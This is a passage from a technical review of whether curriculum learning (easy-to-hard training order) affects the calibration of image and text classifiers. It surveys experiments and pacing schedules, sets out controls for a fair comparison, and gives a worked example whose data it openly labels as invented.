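The bound also depends on accuracy as well as calibration. A two-class network that makes every prediction with a confidence of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time has an ECE of zero, but the average in step 2 is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, and the final bound is higher still. A curriculum could therefore lower the bound by making the network more accurate without improving its calibration.

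ECE is much more closely related to the margins on training data. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, accuracy is 1 in every bin, so ECE is 1 minus the average confidence. Morosini and colleagues show that, for K classes, this ECE is between 1/K times and K − 1 times the average of e^(−margin). As training increases the margins, training ECE has to fall towards zero.

Test ECE did not fall with it. Morosini and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small residual network, on CIFAR-10 with four optimisers. Every network trained with cross-entropy classified at least 99.5% of its training images correctly.

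| Optimiser | Test accuracy, cross-entropy | Training ECE, cross-entropy | Test ECE, cross-entropy | Test ECE, CalMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 75.2% | 0.000 | 0.081 | 0.056 |
| AdamW | 80.7% | 0.000 | 0.061 | 0.045 |
| Muon | 80.3% | 0.003 | 0.065 | 0.019 |
| SAM | 85.0% | 0.006 | 0.020 | 0.017 |

The two networks with the lowest training ECE were among the worst calibrated on test images, and the network with the highest training ECE was the best calibrated. Training ECE was already close to zero for all four networks, so a curriculum that raised confidence on training images could lower it only slightly.

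Morosini and colleagues designed the CalMO loss to increase the robust margin. It adds two penalties to cross-entropy. One applies when the network's probabilities change after the most damaging small alteration of the image, and the other applies when the margin is very sensitive to the input. They reason that a large margin on a training image is of little use if it collapses on a slightly different image, because test images always differ slightly from training images.

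CalMO lowered test ECE with all four optimisers without reducing accuracy. For SAM, the improvement of 0.003 was smaller than the variation between runs. For SGD, accuracy also rose by 4.9 percentage points, so better calibration may partly reflect fewer mistakes. Training ECE rose to between 0.004 and 0.014. These results show that changing the loss can improve calibration on new images, but CalMO did not change the order of the examples. It also needs three extra gradient computations at every step to find the damaging alteration.

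### From training calibration to test calibration

The calibration generalization gap is the difference between a classifier's calibration error on test data and on training data. The term comes from a 2022 paper of the same name by Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues. In their experiments, networks were usually well calibrated on their training data, and the calibration gap was no larger than the ordinary generalization gap, which is the difference between test error and training error.

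Morosini and colleagues' networks fit this pattern. The one trained with SGD had a generalization gap of about 25 percentage points and a calibration gap of about 8 points (0.081). The generalization gap is therefore a loose upper limit, and one that has been observed rather than proven. This suggests that a curriculum could help by bringing test accuracy closer to training accuracy, which would lower the limit on miscalibration. But if a network is already well below the limit, lowering it may not change the network's calibration.

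Calibration also changes during training, and *Rethinking Early Stopping* gives theoretical and experimental evidence that it reaches its best point at a different time from refinement, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Practitioners often keep the version of a network with the lowest validation loss. Because this loss combines calibration loss and refinement loss, that version is a compromise that is best for neither. The paper recommends stopping when refinement is best and correcting calibration afterwards.

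The stopping rule can therefore create or hide an effect of the curriculum on calibration. Suppose easy-first training only delays each stage of training by ten passes. After a fixed number of passes, the curriculum network would be at an earlier stage than its control and might be better calibrated for that reason alone. If each network stopped at its own best refinement, the difference would disappear.

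A proper loss is lowest at the ideal probabilities, which are calibrated, but real networks never reach them exactly. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) prove that a model is still close to calibrated if no smooth adjustment of its probabilities would lower the loss by much.

For the Brier score, the argument takes a few lines. Let S be the smooth calibration error, and let w be the test function for which the average of w(confidence) × (correct − confidence) reaches S. Now change each confidence c to c + S · w(c). The Brier score then falls by

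2S · S − S² · (average of w²),

which is at least S², because w² is never above 1. If S is 0.1, some adjustment therefore lowers the Brier score by at least 0.01. Conversely, if no adjustment can lower it by more than 0.0025, S is at most 0.05.

A large network can make many such adjustments during training by changing the weights of its last layers. This helps explain why networks can be well calibrated without being trained for it. But training makes only the adjustments that lower the training loss, and an overconfident network may need one that raises it.

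Błasiok and colleagues' condition applies to any model, however it was trained, so it can be used to test whether training order affects calibration. A tester can fit an adjustment to each network's predictions, for both the curriculum network and its control, on one part of the held-out data and measure how much it lowers the loss on the rest. If it lowers the loss less for the curriculum network, that is evidence that the curriculum network is better calibrated. The theorems on curricula give no reason to expect this result or its opposite.

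## Building a curriculum and a fair comparison

The theorems leave open whether training order affects calibration on new data, so the question has to be tested by experiment. A curriculum requires a difficulty score and a pacing function, and the experiment needs controls to show which of them caused any change in calibration. Toborek, Seiffarth and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Curriculum Learning in NLP*, surveyed 107 curricula from 90 papers on language processing and found that their notions of difficulty, schedules and aims differ so much that the results are hard to compare.

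### Scoring difficulty

Training images can be ranked by difficulty using the loss of a separately trained network, but only if that network has not memorised them. Wu and colleagues computed ten difficulty rankings for CIFAR-10, and most of them agreed well. The exception was the ranking based on the loss of a ResNet-18 after 200 passes through the data, which had a rank correlation of between 0.07 and 0.10 with the other nine. By then the network's loss was probably close to zero on every image, so there was almost no difference in loss to rank them by.

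To fix this, they scored each image with a network that had not trained on it. They split the training set into four parts, trained a ResNet-18 on three of them for 30 passes, and recorded its loss on each image in the fourth. Doing this for all four parts takes the equivalent of 4 × 30 × ¾ = 90 passes over the full training set, nearly as many as the 100 in the run that uses the scores.

A network gives a high loss to an image it has not trained on if the label is wrong, but also if the image is correctly labelled but unusual. Kommalage, Mohottala and colleagues (2026), in *Confusion-Aware Transfer Teacher Curriculum Learning Framework*, tried to separate these cases. They score difficulty by multiplying 1 minus the probability of the labelled class by a measure of how concentrated the remaining probability is on one other class. They expect this to filter out mislabelled images, but it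 may do the opposite. If a clear photograph of a cat is labelled "fox", a good network might give "fox" a probability of 0.03 and "cat" 0.95. Both factors are then high, so the image ranks among the hardest.

Training dynamics, the record of a network's predictions over a whole training run, contain more information. *Training Dynamics for Curriculum Learning* (Christopoulou, Lampouras and Iacobacci, 2022) uses three statistics for each example: the average probability of the labelled class, the standard deviation of that probability, and the number of passes in which the network classifies the example correctly. An example whose labelled class gets 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 over five passes has an average of 0.58 and a standard deviation of 0.26. One that stays at 0.05 has a standard deviation of zero.

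The second pattern suggests a wrong label. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) found that predictions for mislabelled images mostly disagreed with the given labels throughout training, while predictions for hard but correctly labelled images agreed at some points and not at others. The separation is imperfect because a network may also never learn a correctly labelled image. This check requires one complete extra training run.

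Another option is to ask several people to label each example and use their disagreement as a measure of difficulty. *Four Quadrants of Difficulty* (Toborek, Müller and Bauckhage, 2026) compares this with three other kinds of signal, classified by whether they come from people or models and whether they depend on the task. For example, sentence length is a human-designed signal that doesn't depend on the task, while a network's training loss is a model signal that does.

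Their data came from SNLI, a set of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They fine-tuned three language models with ten random seeds each and recorded the training dynamics of 3,647 pairs. Sentence length, word rarity and the other task-independent signals were almost uncorrelated with what the models found hard (at most 0.05 in absolute value). Together, these signals explained less than 10% of the variation in any of the training statistics. Disagreement among four labellers had a stronger correlation, −0.30, with the models' average probability for the labelled class. This still accounts for only 9% of the variation, so the pairs that humans found hard were mostly not the ones that the models found hard.

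Measuring human disagreement is also expensive, since four labels for each of 50,000 images means 200,000 labels. *A Survey on Curriculum Learning* (2020) describes a cheaper approach, in which people rate the difficulty of some images and a regression model predicts the ratings of the rest. Mislabelled images cause a different error when difficulty is scored by disagreement. If four people all call an image a cat but the dataset labels it "fox", the score puts the image among the easiest, and the curriculum trains on the wrong label from the start.

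The difficulty score that takes the least computation is the current loss of the network being trained. Self-paced learning uses this score. The network trains on examples whose loss is below a threshold, and the threshold rises over time. In *CurBench*, a benchmark of curriculum methods, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) trace the method to Kumar and colleagues in 2010. It doesn't need a second network, but the ranking depends on a network that has not yet learned much.

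Weinshall and Amir expected that with noisy labels, examples with a low current loss would tend to be those that are easy for the best possible model. In CurBench, however, self-paced learning did badly with noisy labels. On CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels randomised, a ResNet-18 reached 70.7% accuracy with self-paced learning, 82.8% with standard training, and 86.9% with a curriculum from a separate teacher network. But the teacher had trained on clean labels, which someone with a noisy dataset usually doesn't have.

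Hard examples are not always mislabeled. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) reports that the hardest examples in a dataset of preferences between pairs of answers made a language model worse. Reversing the labels of the hardest 40% did not help, so wrong labels were not the main cause. Before using any difficulty score, the tester should therefore count the wrong labels in a sample of the "hardest" images.

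### Choosing the pace

A pacing function needs a starting share b of the data and a point a at which the full dataset is in use, as a fraction of the T training steps. With N examples and u = min(t/(aT), 1), three common choices are:

- Linear: g(t) = N · (b + (1 − b) · u)
- Logarithmic: g(t) = N · (b + (1 − b) · log₁₀(1 + 9u))
- Single step: g(t) = bN while t < aT, then N

*Sensitivity of Stability* (2025) gives the linear and logarithmic forms. Hacohen and Weinshall use the single step and also a staircase, which multiplies the size of the dataset by a factor c every s steps:

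g(t) = N · min(b · c^⌊t/s⌋, 1)

The table below applies these rules to 50,000 images and 40,000 steps, with 125 images per step. Each schedule starts with 10,000 images and uses all 50,000 from step 32,000 onward, so b = 0.2 and a = 0.8. The staircase grows by a factor of 1.5 every 8,000 steps. The last two columns show how many times the network trains on the easiest image and the hardest image.

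| Schedule | Step 0 | Step 8,000 | Step 16,000 | Step 24,000 | Step 32,000 | Easiest image | Hardest image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 | 181 | 20 |
| Logarithmic | 10,000 | 30,500 | 39,600 | 45,600 | 50,000 | 142 | 20 |
| Staircase | 10,000 | 15,000 | 22,500 | 33,800 | 50,000 | 261 | 20 |
| Single step | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 420 | 20 |
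| Standard training | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100 | 100 |

A curriculum therefore changes both the order of the images and how often the network trains on each one. With the single step, the network trains on the easiest images 21 times as often as on the hardest. Repetition alone could make it more confident on the easiest images.

Continuous weights avoid a sharp cut-off. If r is an image's rank, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest, a simple rule is

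w(r, t) = 1 − r · (1 − u).

At the start, the easiest image has weight 1 and the hardest has weight 0. By step aT, every weight is 1. The average weight starts at 0.5, so with plain gradient descent the updates are initially about half their normal size. Dividing by the average weight corrects this.

Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues (2025), in *LiLAW*, let the weights adapt during training instead. If p is the probability of the labelled class and q is the highest probability of any class, an example's weight is

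σ(αp − q) + σ(q − βp) + exp(−(δp − q)²/2),

where σ is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The first term favours easy examples, the second hard ones and the third those in between. After every training batch, the method adjusts α, β and δ to lower the loss on a batch of validation examples. Those validation labels influence training, so the tester can't also use them to measure calibration on new data.

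### Thousands of orderings

Wu and colleagues ran the largest test of whether the ranking matters. They combined six families of pacing function with six values of a and five of b, for 180 schedules. They ran each schedule with the easiest images first, with the hardest first and in random order, using three random seeds for each order. In each run, they trained a ResNet-50 on 45,000 images from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 for 35,200 steps, the equivalent of 100 ordinary passes through those images. They used the other 5,000 training images to choose the best schedule and stopping time.

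With so many schedules, some will look good by chance. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points across seeds, the average of three runs has a standard deviation of about 0.17. The best of 180 such averages will be about 0.5 points above the true mean, even if every schedule is equally good. To allow for this, Wu and colleagues also trained 540 networks in the standard way, divided them into 180 groups of three and took the best group average as a baseline.

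Many schedules beat the average of the 540 standard runs, but none was significantly better than the best group of those runs. The order of examples made no clear difference. A random order produced the highest average accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the best single run on CIFAR-100. Any small benefit therefore came from the growing dataset, not the difficulty ranking.

This may be because ordinary networks already learn images in a fairly consistent order, which a curriculum hardly changed. Training on the hardest images first did change the order, making networks learn difficult images sooner.

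With shorter training, however, easy-first training beat standard training. Its advantage was larger at 352 steps (about one pass through the data) than at 1,760 steps (about five passes). At 352 steps, the random order also beat standard training, so part of that gain came from the growing dataset.

Easy-first training also did best by a large margin on CIFAR-100 when 20% to 80% of the labels were wrong. At noise levels of 20% and 60%, the best schedules never used the noisy examples, so the advantage came from leaving out bad data. The same pattern appeared on Food-101, a dataset of 101 kinds of dish, and on a larger version with noisy labels, although the experiment on the larger version used only one seed.

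All of these results are about accuracy, so the study does not show that a random order would match a curriculum on calibration.

### Later comparisons

Kommalage and colleagues also included a random-order control. They divided CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images into five equal groups by difficulty and added one group every 20 passes, for a total of 100 passes. The table shows test accuracy with two learning-rate schedules. One lowers the learning rate smoothly to zero over the whole run, and the other restarts from the full rate each time a group is added.

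| Training | ResNet-18, one decay | ResNet-18, restarts | VGG-16, one decay | VGG-16, restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.20% | 88.30% | 89.57% | 89.48% |
| Random order | 84.44% | 87.30% | 88.05% | 89.01% |
| Easy first | 86.13% | 87.53% | 87.86% | 88.75% |
| Hard first | 79.94% | 86.43% | 87.18% | 88.64% |

Standard training had the highest accuracy throughout. On ResNet-18, the easy-first order beat the random one by 1.7 percentage points with a single learning-rate decay, but by only 0.2 points with restarts. By the time the last group of images entered, the single decay had cut the learning rate to less than a tenth of its initial value, which left the network little chance to learn them. Much of the apparent effect of order therefore came from the learning rate. The paper reports one accuracy per configuration and no spread between seeds, so differences as small as 0.2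 points could be chance.

Matching the number of passes also put training on the growing datasets at a disadvantage. If each pass covers only the images in use at that stage, the five stages amount to 20 × (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 1.0) = 60 passes over the full dataset, compared with 100 for standard training.

In CurBench, Zhou and colleagues compared 15 curriculum methods on 15 datasets of images, text and graphs, with five seeds for each combination. They report consistent improvements over standard training, mostly larger when labels are noisy. But their main results show only the best method in each case. For ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10, the best method reached 92.9%, compared with 92.3% for standard training, but 11 of the 15 methods did worse than standard training. With 40% label noise, 13 did worse, and the best method was the one with the teacher trained on clean labels. CurBench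 also has no random-order control, so it cannot show whether a gain came from ranking examples by difficulty.

Studies of language models conflict on whether the order of training examples matters. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) found no consistent advantage for a curriculum over random sampling in models trained on deductive reasoning problems with a fixed budget. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that reversing one easy-to-hard order lowered a small model's accuracy. Neither result is about calibration, but together they are a reason to include both a random and a reversed order in any test.

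### The four arms of a calibration test

Three of the arms are standard training, the curriculum, and a random-order control, which grows the dataset as the curriculum does but adds examples in random order. The difference between the control and standard training measures the effect of growing the dataset, and the difference between the curriculum and the control measures the effect of ranking the examples.

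The fourth arm is an anti-curriculum, which trains on hard images first. If easy-first and hard-first training both improve calibration over random order, the benefit doesn't come from starting with easy images. It might come from grouping images of similar difficulty.

The usual anti-curriculum reverses the number of repetitions as well as the order. In the linear schedule above, the network would train on the hardest image 181 times and the easiest 20 times. *Curriculum Learning as Transport* (2026) kept total exposure fixed by running the same sequence of data mixtures backwards, and also tested, as a control, one constant mixture with the same total exposure. The constant mixture kept more of the performance on easy examples but missed the curriculum's gains on hard ones, and the reversed sequence often did harm. If a curriculum changes confidence on easy images, the constant mixture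 is worth adding as a fifth arm to check whether repetition is the cause.

All arms need the same number of updates, with the same number of images per update. Training time can still differ. In CurBench, most methods took between 106 and 214 minutes to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but three that use validation data to learn example weights took more than 600 minutes. The comparison should also report the compute used to calculate difficulty scores.

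Equal tuning matters just as much. *Curriculum Learning with Adam* (2023) found that a curriculum can interact with the Adam optimiser to temporarily enlarge the updates, as a higher learning rate would. This helped when the learning rate was badly chosen, but with well-chosen settings, plain Adam beat every curriculum in the study. Each arm should therefore get its own search over learning rates and schedules, with the same number of trials and the same selection criterion on validation data. Choosing the curriculum's settings for low calibration error and the baseline's for high accuracy would favour the curriculum.

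Each arm also needs several seeds, and each seed of the control needs a new random order, because a single order might be unusually good by chance. If ECE varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.004, the difference between two arms with five seeds each has a standard error of 0.004 × √(2/5) = 0.0025, so a true improvement of 0.005 would be barely detectable. The choice of test examples adds further uncertainty, which the tester can estimate with paired intervals.

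### Separating calibration from accuracy

Results for each arm should include confidence and accuracy separately for each difficulty group, because a change in accuracy alone can shrink the gap between them.

Another check is to compare two networks only on images where they predict the same class. Both networks are then right and wrong on the same images, so any difference between their gaps comes from confidence alone. Choosing images this way requires no test labels, so it avoids the bias that comes from defining difficulty by the outcome. However, these images will be easier than average, because networks tend to disagree on hard ones.

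The tester should record average confidence and accuracy at regular intervals, separately for easy and hard images in both the training and held-out data. The final values alone can't show how a difference arose. If the curriculum network is more confident on easy images at step 10,000 but matches the control at step 40,000, later training erased the effect. If its whole curve looks like the control's shifted 4,000 steps later, the curriculum only delayed training.

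These records also help check that the curriculum ran as planned. Hard training images are effectively held-out data until the curriculum introduces them. Suppose the same label-free score defines "hard" in both the training and held-out sets, and the score comes from networks that did not train on the images they score. The classifier's confidence should then be nearly the same on hard training images as on hard held-out images at first, and so should its accuracy. The two sets should diverge once the hard training images come into use. If they diverge earlier, the classifier is probably training on images that the schedule should have excluded.

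Measurements on training images should use the original images, without the random flips and crops that many training programs apply. For a similar reason, Wu and colleagues computed difficulty on a second, unaltered copy of the data.

### How the comparison goes wrong

A training run may end before the curriculum has introduced all the hard examples. Some of Wu and colleagues' schedules used a = 1.6, which means they would need 1.6 times the available training to reach the full dataset. With a linear pace and b = 0.2, such a run ends with 35,000 of 50,000 images and never uses the hardest 15,000. Early stopping can have the same effect. The problem shows up as similar accuracy on hard training images and hard held-out images, whereas a fully trained network would do much better on the training images.

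Such a run tests both which data to leave out and which order to use. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) separated the two effects by taking the data a language model had seen up to its best point in a curriculum, shuffling it, and training the model again. Training on the shuffled subset beat training on the full data in random order, so leaving out the hardest text had helped, but training on the subset in curriculum order worked better still.

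Sorting by difficulty can also remove rare classes from the early stages. In a set of 50,000 X-rays of which 5,000 show disease, the diseased ones might all be in the harder half. With the linear schedule above, the network would then train for 12,000 steps without any diseased X-rays, and could lower its loss by predicting "healthy" for every image with a confidence close to 1. Counting the images of each class at every stage reveals the problem. Wu and colleagues avoided it by ranking images within each class, and *Development and Comparison of Scoring Functions in Curriculum Learning* (2022) likewise keeps the class proportions of the full dataset at every stage.

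Choosing the pacing schedule on the test set makes a curriculum look better than it is. With a standard deviation of 0.004 between seeds and three runs per schedule, the best of 30 equally good schedules would appear to lower ECE by about 0.005. This gain disappears when someone tests the chosen schedule on fresh images. Researchers inflate the effect in the same way if they try many difficulty scores, or several ways of dividing the test images into easy and hard, and report the one with the largest effect.

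The remaining problem is an undertrained baseline. Its accuracy may be below what others report for the same network and data, or its validation accuracy may still be rising when training stops. A curriculum that helps only because it speeds up learning will then look as if it improves the final network. Training both arms for twice as long, with the learning rate tuned again, shows whether the advantage lasts. An undertrained baseline can also hide a calibration benefit of the curriculum, because overconfidence often grows late in training and the baseline may be better calibrated than it would be if fully trained.

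### Reading the results

The numbers in the table below are invented. They represent averages over ten seeds per arm, measured on 5,000 easy and 5,000 hard held-out images. The standard error of the difference between two arms' gaps is 0.004.

| Arm (invented data) | Easy: accuracy | Easy: confidence | Easy: gap | Hard: accuracy | Hard: confidence | Hard: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.960 | 0.985 | +0.025 | 0.700 | 0.850 | +0.150 |
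| Random-order control | 0.958 | 0.978 | +0.020 | 0.690 | 0.810 | +0.120 |
| Curriculum | 0.960 | 0.988 | +0.028 | 0.700 | 0.800 | +0.100 |
| Anti-curriculum | 0.950 | 0.965 | +0.015 | 0.690 | 0.815 | +0.125 |

On hard images, the curriculum lowers overconfidence by 0.050 compared with standard training. The random-order control lowers it by 0.030 without any ranking, so the ranking accounts for only 0.020. Without that control, the full 0.050 would appear to come from easy-first training. The 0.020 difference is five standard errors, too large to be chance. Half of it comes from the curriculum's higher accuracy (0.700 against 0.690 for the random order) and half from its lower confidence (0.800 against 0.810). The anti-curriculum is no better than the random order on hard images, which suggests that the benefit depends on starting with the easy ones.

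On easy images, the curriculum increases overconfidence by 0.008 compared with the control. This increase is two standard errors, so the evidence is weaker, but we would expect this kind of harm if easy-first training raises confidence where the network is already overconfident. Pooling the two groups would hide the increase, because the average gap over all 10,000 images is 0.064 with the curriculum and 0.070 with the control, which looks like a small improvement everywhere.

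Every arm is overconfident on both groups, so lowering all the confidences after training might remove more of the calibration error than the curriculum did. Standard training followed by temperature scaling therefore belongs in the comparison as another baseline.

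## Experiments that measured calibration under a curriculum

Most experiments on curricula report accuracy but not calibration. Obadinma's thesis at Queen's University in Canada, *The Effect of Biased Training Regimes*, examined how a curriculum affects calibration. The curriculum had little effect in standard training. When some training labels were wrong, it could make networks much better calibrated while keeping their accuracy competitive. Its settings needed careful tuning because poor choices led to miscalibration.

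The benefit under label noise may not come from putting easy examples first. If an anti-curriculum with the same pacing improved calibration just as much, the cause would probably be something the two schedules share, such as the many repetitions of a small early subset. Wu and colleagues also found gains in accuracy under label noise, so calibration may have improved partly because the classifiers made fewer mistakes.

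The exact order can matter little for accuracy. When Kommalage and colleagues shuffled the order of their five difficulty groups, the most accurate order for VGG-16 began with the second-easiest group and put the easiest fourth. It beat both the strict easy-first order and its reverse by less than half a percentage point.

### Why label noise is a special case

Suppose someone replaces 40% of the labels in a ten-class dataset with random ones. One random label in ten is correct by chance, so 64% of the labels are correct, and each of the nine wrong classes gets 4%. A network that fits these frequencies gives the true class of a clear photograph a probability of 0.64. It still picks the true class nearly every time, so on correctly labelled test images it is underconfident by about 0.36. If training continues until the network memorises individual labels, it may instead give confident wrong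 answers to test images that resemble mislabelled training images.

An easy-first schedule can reduce both errors because it delays training on high-loss images, but cleaning the dataset would also reduce them. At some noise levels, Wu and colleagues' best schedules never included the noisy images. A calibration gain from such a schedule would be evidence that leaving out bad labels helps, regardless of the order of the other examples.

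The gain also depends on clean test labels. If 40% of the test labels are random too, a confidence of 0.64 is correct, and a curriculum that raised it to 0.95 would make the network look overconfident.

Obadinma also studied datasets in which some classes are rare, and found that popular calibration measures hide high miscalibration on those classes. His alternative is based on the contraharmonic mean, which divides the sum of the squared errors by the sum of the errors and so gives large errors more weight. For two classes with calibration errors of 0.02 and 0.20, the ordinary mean is 0.11 and the contraharmonic mean is 0.18. Rare classes are often among the hardest, so a study of curricula that reports only one pooled ECE could miss a change in their calibration.

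### Curricula combined with label smoothing

Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023), in *Confidence-Aware Calibration and Scoring Functions for Curriculum Learning*, report ECE for curricula on images and text. For images, they trained on CIFAR10-H, which consists of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, each labelled by about 50 people, and tested on the 50,000 images normally used for training. They used ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, both pretrained on ImageNet. For text, they predicted which of 20 emotions an artwork's title evokes, using 4,105 titles that average about six words. They trained BERT and a second transformer model on 80% of the titles and tested on the rest.

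They ranked the training examples by two scores: the probability that an ordinarily trained network gives to the labelled class, and the standard deviation of the votes across classes. With ten classes, the standard deviation is 0.30 for a unanimous vote, 0.24 for an eight-to-two split and 0.20 for an even split between two classes, so a high value means an easy example. The curriculum ignores the loss on examples that score below a threshold, and lowers the threshold step by step until all examples count.

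Ao and colleagues ran these curricula only with two new versions of label smoothing, a technique that moves part of the target probability from the labelled class to the others. In their versions the amount moved depends on the example:

amount = α + γ × confidence,

where the confidence comes either from the network or from the human votes. Take α = γ = 0.1 and ten classes as an illustration. An easy example with a confidence of 0.9 has an amount of 0.19, which leaves a target of 0.83 for the labelled class. A hard example with a confidence of 0.2 has a target of 0.89. With a positive γ, the loss therefore asks for less confidence on easy examples, whereas the APW analysis suggests that a curriculum produces more.

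The effect of the curriculum has to come from comparing rows with the same loss. The table shows ECE, measured with 15 bins.

| Loss | Curriculum ranked by | ResNet-34 | DenseNet-121 | BERT | Second transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | No curriculum | 0.1198 | 0.1251 | 0.1824 | 0.1644 |
| Ordinary label smoothing | No curriculum | 0.0705 | 0.0548 | 0.1651 | 0.1216 |
| Model-confidence smoothing | No curriculum | 0.0557 | 0.0437 | 0.1782 | 0.1088 |
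| Model-confidence smoothing | Model confidence | 0.0560 | 0.0413 | 0.1481 | 0.0986 |
| Model-confidence smoothing | Human confidence | 0.0543 | 0.0556 | 0.1623 | 0.1655 |
| Human-confidence smoothing | No curriculum | 0.0503 | 0.0397 | 0.1791 | 0.1036 |
| Human-confidence smoothing | Model confidence | 0.0623 | 0.0521 | 0.1561 | 0.0906 |
| Human-confidence smoothing | Human confidence | 0.0473 | 0.0360 | 0.1534 | 0.0918 |

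In the 16 comparisons with the same loss, ECE fell in 11 and rose in 5. On images, it fell in 4 and rose in 4, with an average rise of 0.003. The largest fall on images was 0.004, whereas ordinary label smoothing without a curriculum lowered ResNet-34's ECE by 0.049.

The text results look better. With a curriculum, ECE fell by 0.010 to 0.030 in seven of eight comparisons, but rose by 0.057 in the eighth. Part of BERT's improvement only offsets the effect of the two new kinds of smoothing, which without a curriculum gave it a higher ECE (0.178 and 0.179) than ordinary label smoothing did (0.165). BERT's best ECE with a curriculum was 0.148, which is 0.017 lower than with ordinary smoothing.

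The text test set is also small, at about 820 titles. A perfectly calibrated classifier with 68% accuracy and predictions spread evenly over 15 bins would have an ECE of about 0.05 on this set by chance alone. The paper reports one number for each configuration and doesn't report how much results vary between training runs, so a change of 0.01 is hard to interpret.

Accuracy rose in 15 of the 16 comparisons, by 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points, which could lower ECE by itself. When model confidence was used for both the smoothing and the ranking, BERT's accuracy rose by 1.1 points and its ECE fell by 3.0. If BERT was overconfident at every confidence level, the accuracy gain accounts for more than a third of that fall. When human confidence was used for both, DenseNet-121's accuracy rose by 0.94 points, but its ECE fell by only 0.37. If that network was also overconfident at every confidence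 level, its average confidence rose by 0.57 points, and its calibration improved only because its accuracy rose more.

Ao and colleagues did not run a curriculum with plain cross-entropy or ordinary label smoothing. They also had no random-order control and no anti-curriculum, so their results can't separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of the growing dataset. They don't report results separately for easy and hard test examples.

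Ao and colleagues tuned the starting share of easy examples, the length of the curriculum and the weight γ, but they describe only a training set and a test set. If they tuned on the test set, the results are biased in favour of the curriculum. In all their experiments, accuracy was highest when the curriculum started with a larger share of the data and ended earlier, and so was closest to ordinary training.

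### Removing the hard examples

*Calibrating Deep Neural Networks Using Explicit Regularisation and Dynamic Data* (2023) describes a method that shrinks the training set instead of enlarging it, by removing the examples on which the network has low confidence every few passes. The network then makes more high-confidence predictions on test images. This fits the blurry-photograph example, where leaving out the high-loss images pushed the best probability of "cat" towards 1.

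The paper also reports very good calibration, but this result is for the pruning and a regulariser used together. According to the paper, other calibration methods lower confidence even on examples that deserve high confidence, and the pruning is meant to counteract that. Training also ends on the easy examples, so the result doesn't show what happens when a network starts with them.

### Finding camouflaged objects

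*Supervision-Adaptive Curriculum and Guarded Anti-Curriculum Learning for Dense Prediction* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration in image segmentation, where a network classifies every pixel. The main task is finding camouflaged objects, so the network labels each pixel as object or background. The researchers trained a network called RUN separately with standard training, their earlier method CurriSeg, and their new method PaceShift.

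The first of PaceShift's two phases begins with ten passes over all the images. The method then keeps the 60% with the highest reliability scores and gradually readmits the rest until pass 60. The score is based mostly on how well the network's output agrees with the human-drawn outline. It also depends, to a lesser extent, on how stable the output is when the image or the network changes slightly and on how certain the network is. The method also weights each image by how its score has changed over training and gives uncertain pixels less weight early on.

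The second phase lasts ten passes and makes the task harder by filtering fine detail out of the images. It compares the network's outputs at several strengths of filtering and trains the network to prefer the output that scores best on correctness and stability. A penalty keeps the network close to its state at the end of the first phase.

The table compares single runs on COD10K, a dataset of camouflaged objects. The last row is a control in which He and colleagues rewarded confidence directly.

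| Training | ECE | Gap near object boundaries | Average confidence on wrong pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.019 | 0.121 | 0.86 |
| Standard, then temperature scaling | 0.010 | 0.102 | 0.80 |
| CurriSeg | 0.016 | 0.096 | 0.82 |
| PaceShift | 0.011 | 0.074 | 0.79 |
| Direct reward for confidence | 0.024 | 0.148 | 0.94 |

PaceShift lowered ECE from 0.019 to 0.011. Temperature scaling, which fits a single number on separate labelled images, did slightly better. PaceShift needs no such images for calibration, and it did better on the other two measures. However, those measures use the true outline to select pixels, so they do not strictly measure calibration. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier has some confidence on the pixels it gets wrong. He and colleagues treat these measures as diagnostics and rely on ECE for calibration.

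ECE pools all the pixels. When the object is small, most pixels are background far from any boundary, which is easy to classify. The pooled ECE can therefore be low even when the calibration error is large on the few difficult pixels around the outline.

The first phase alone is the closest this study comes to a curriculum. Its average ECE over five runs was 0.015, with a standard deviation of 0.001, compared with 0.011 for the full method. Roughly half of the improvement over standard training came with the first phase. But that phase selects images and reweights both the images and their pixels, and He and colleagues did not measure calibration for each of these parts separately.

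Training time may also have contributed. In the main accuracy experiments, the baseline networks followed their own, longer schedules. FEDER, for example, trained for 100 passes, while its curriculum versions trained for 70. If the baseline in the calibration comparison also trained for longer, it had more time to become overconfident.

He and colleagues carefully tested the effect of order, but they measured only segmentation quality. They changed only the ranking and kept the schedule, the number of updates and the weighting the same. The score below runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the predicted shape matches the true one.

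| Ranking of the images | Segmentation score |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.878 |
| Lowest loss first | 0.877 |
| Highest loss first | 0.878 |
| Highest confidence first | 0.877 |
| Most reliable first, updated during training | 0.881 |

Ranking examples by loss or confidence did no better than a random order. Without an ECE for the random order, we can't tell whether that order would also have reached 0.015.

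### When easy examples teach a shortcut

In a separate experiment, He and colleagues trained RUN with a conventional easy-first schedule. It scored 0.871 on segmentation, against 0.878 with standard training. They suspected that in many easy-looking images, a difference in fine texture reveals the object. A network that trains on these images first can learn to rely on texture, which doesn't help it find a well-hidden animal.

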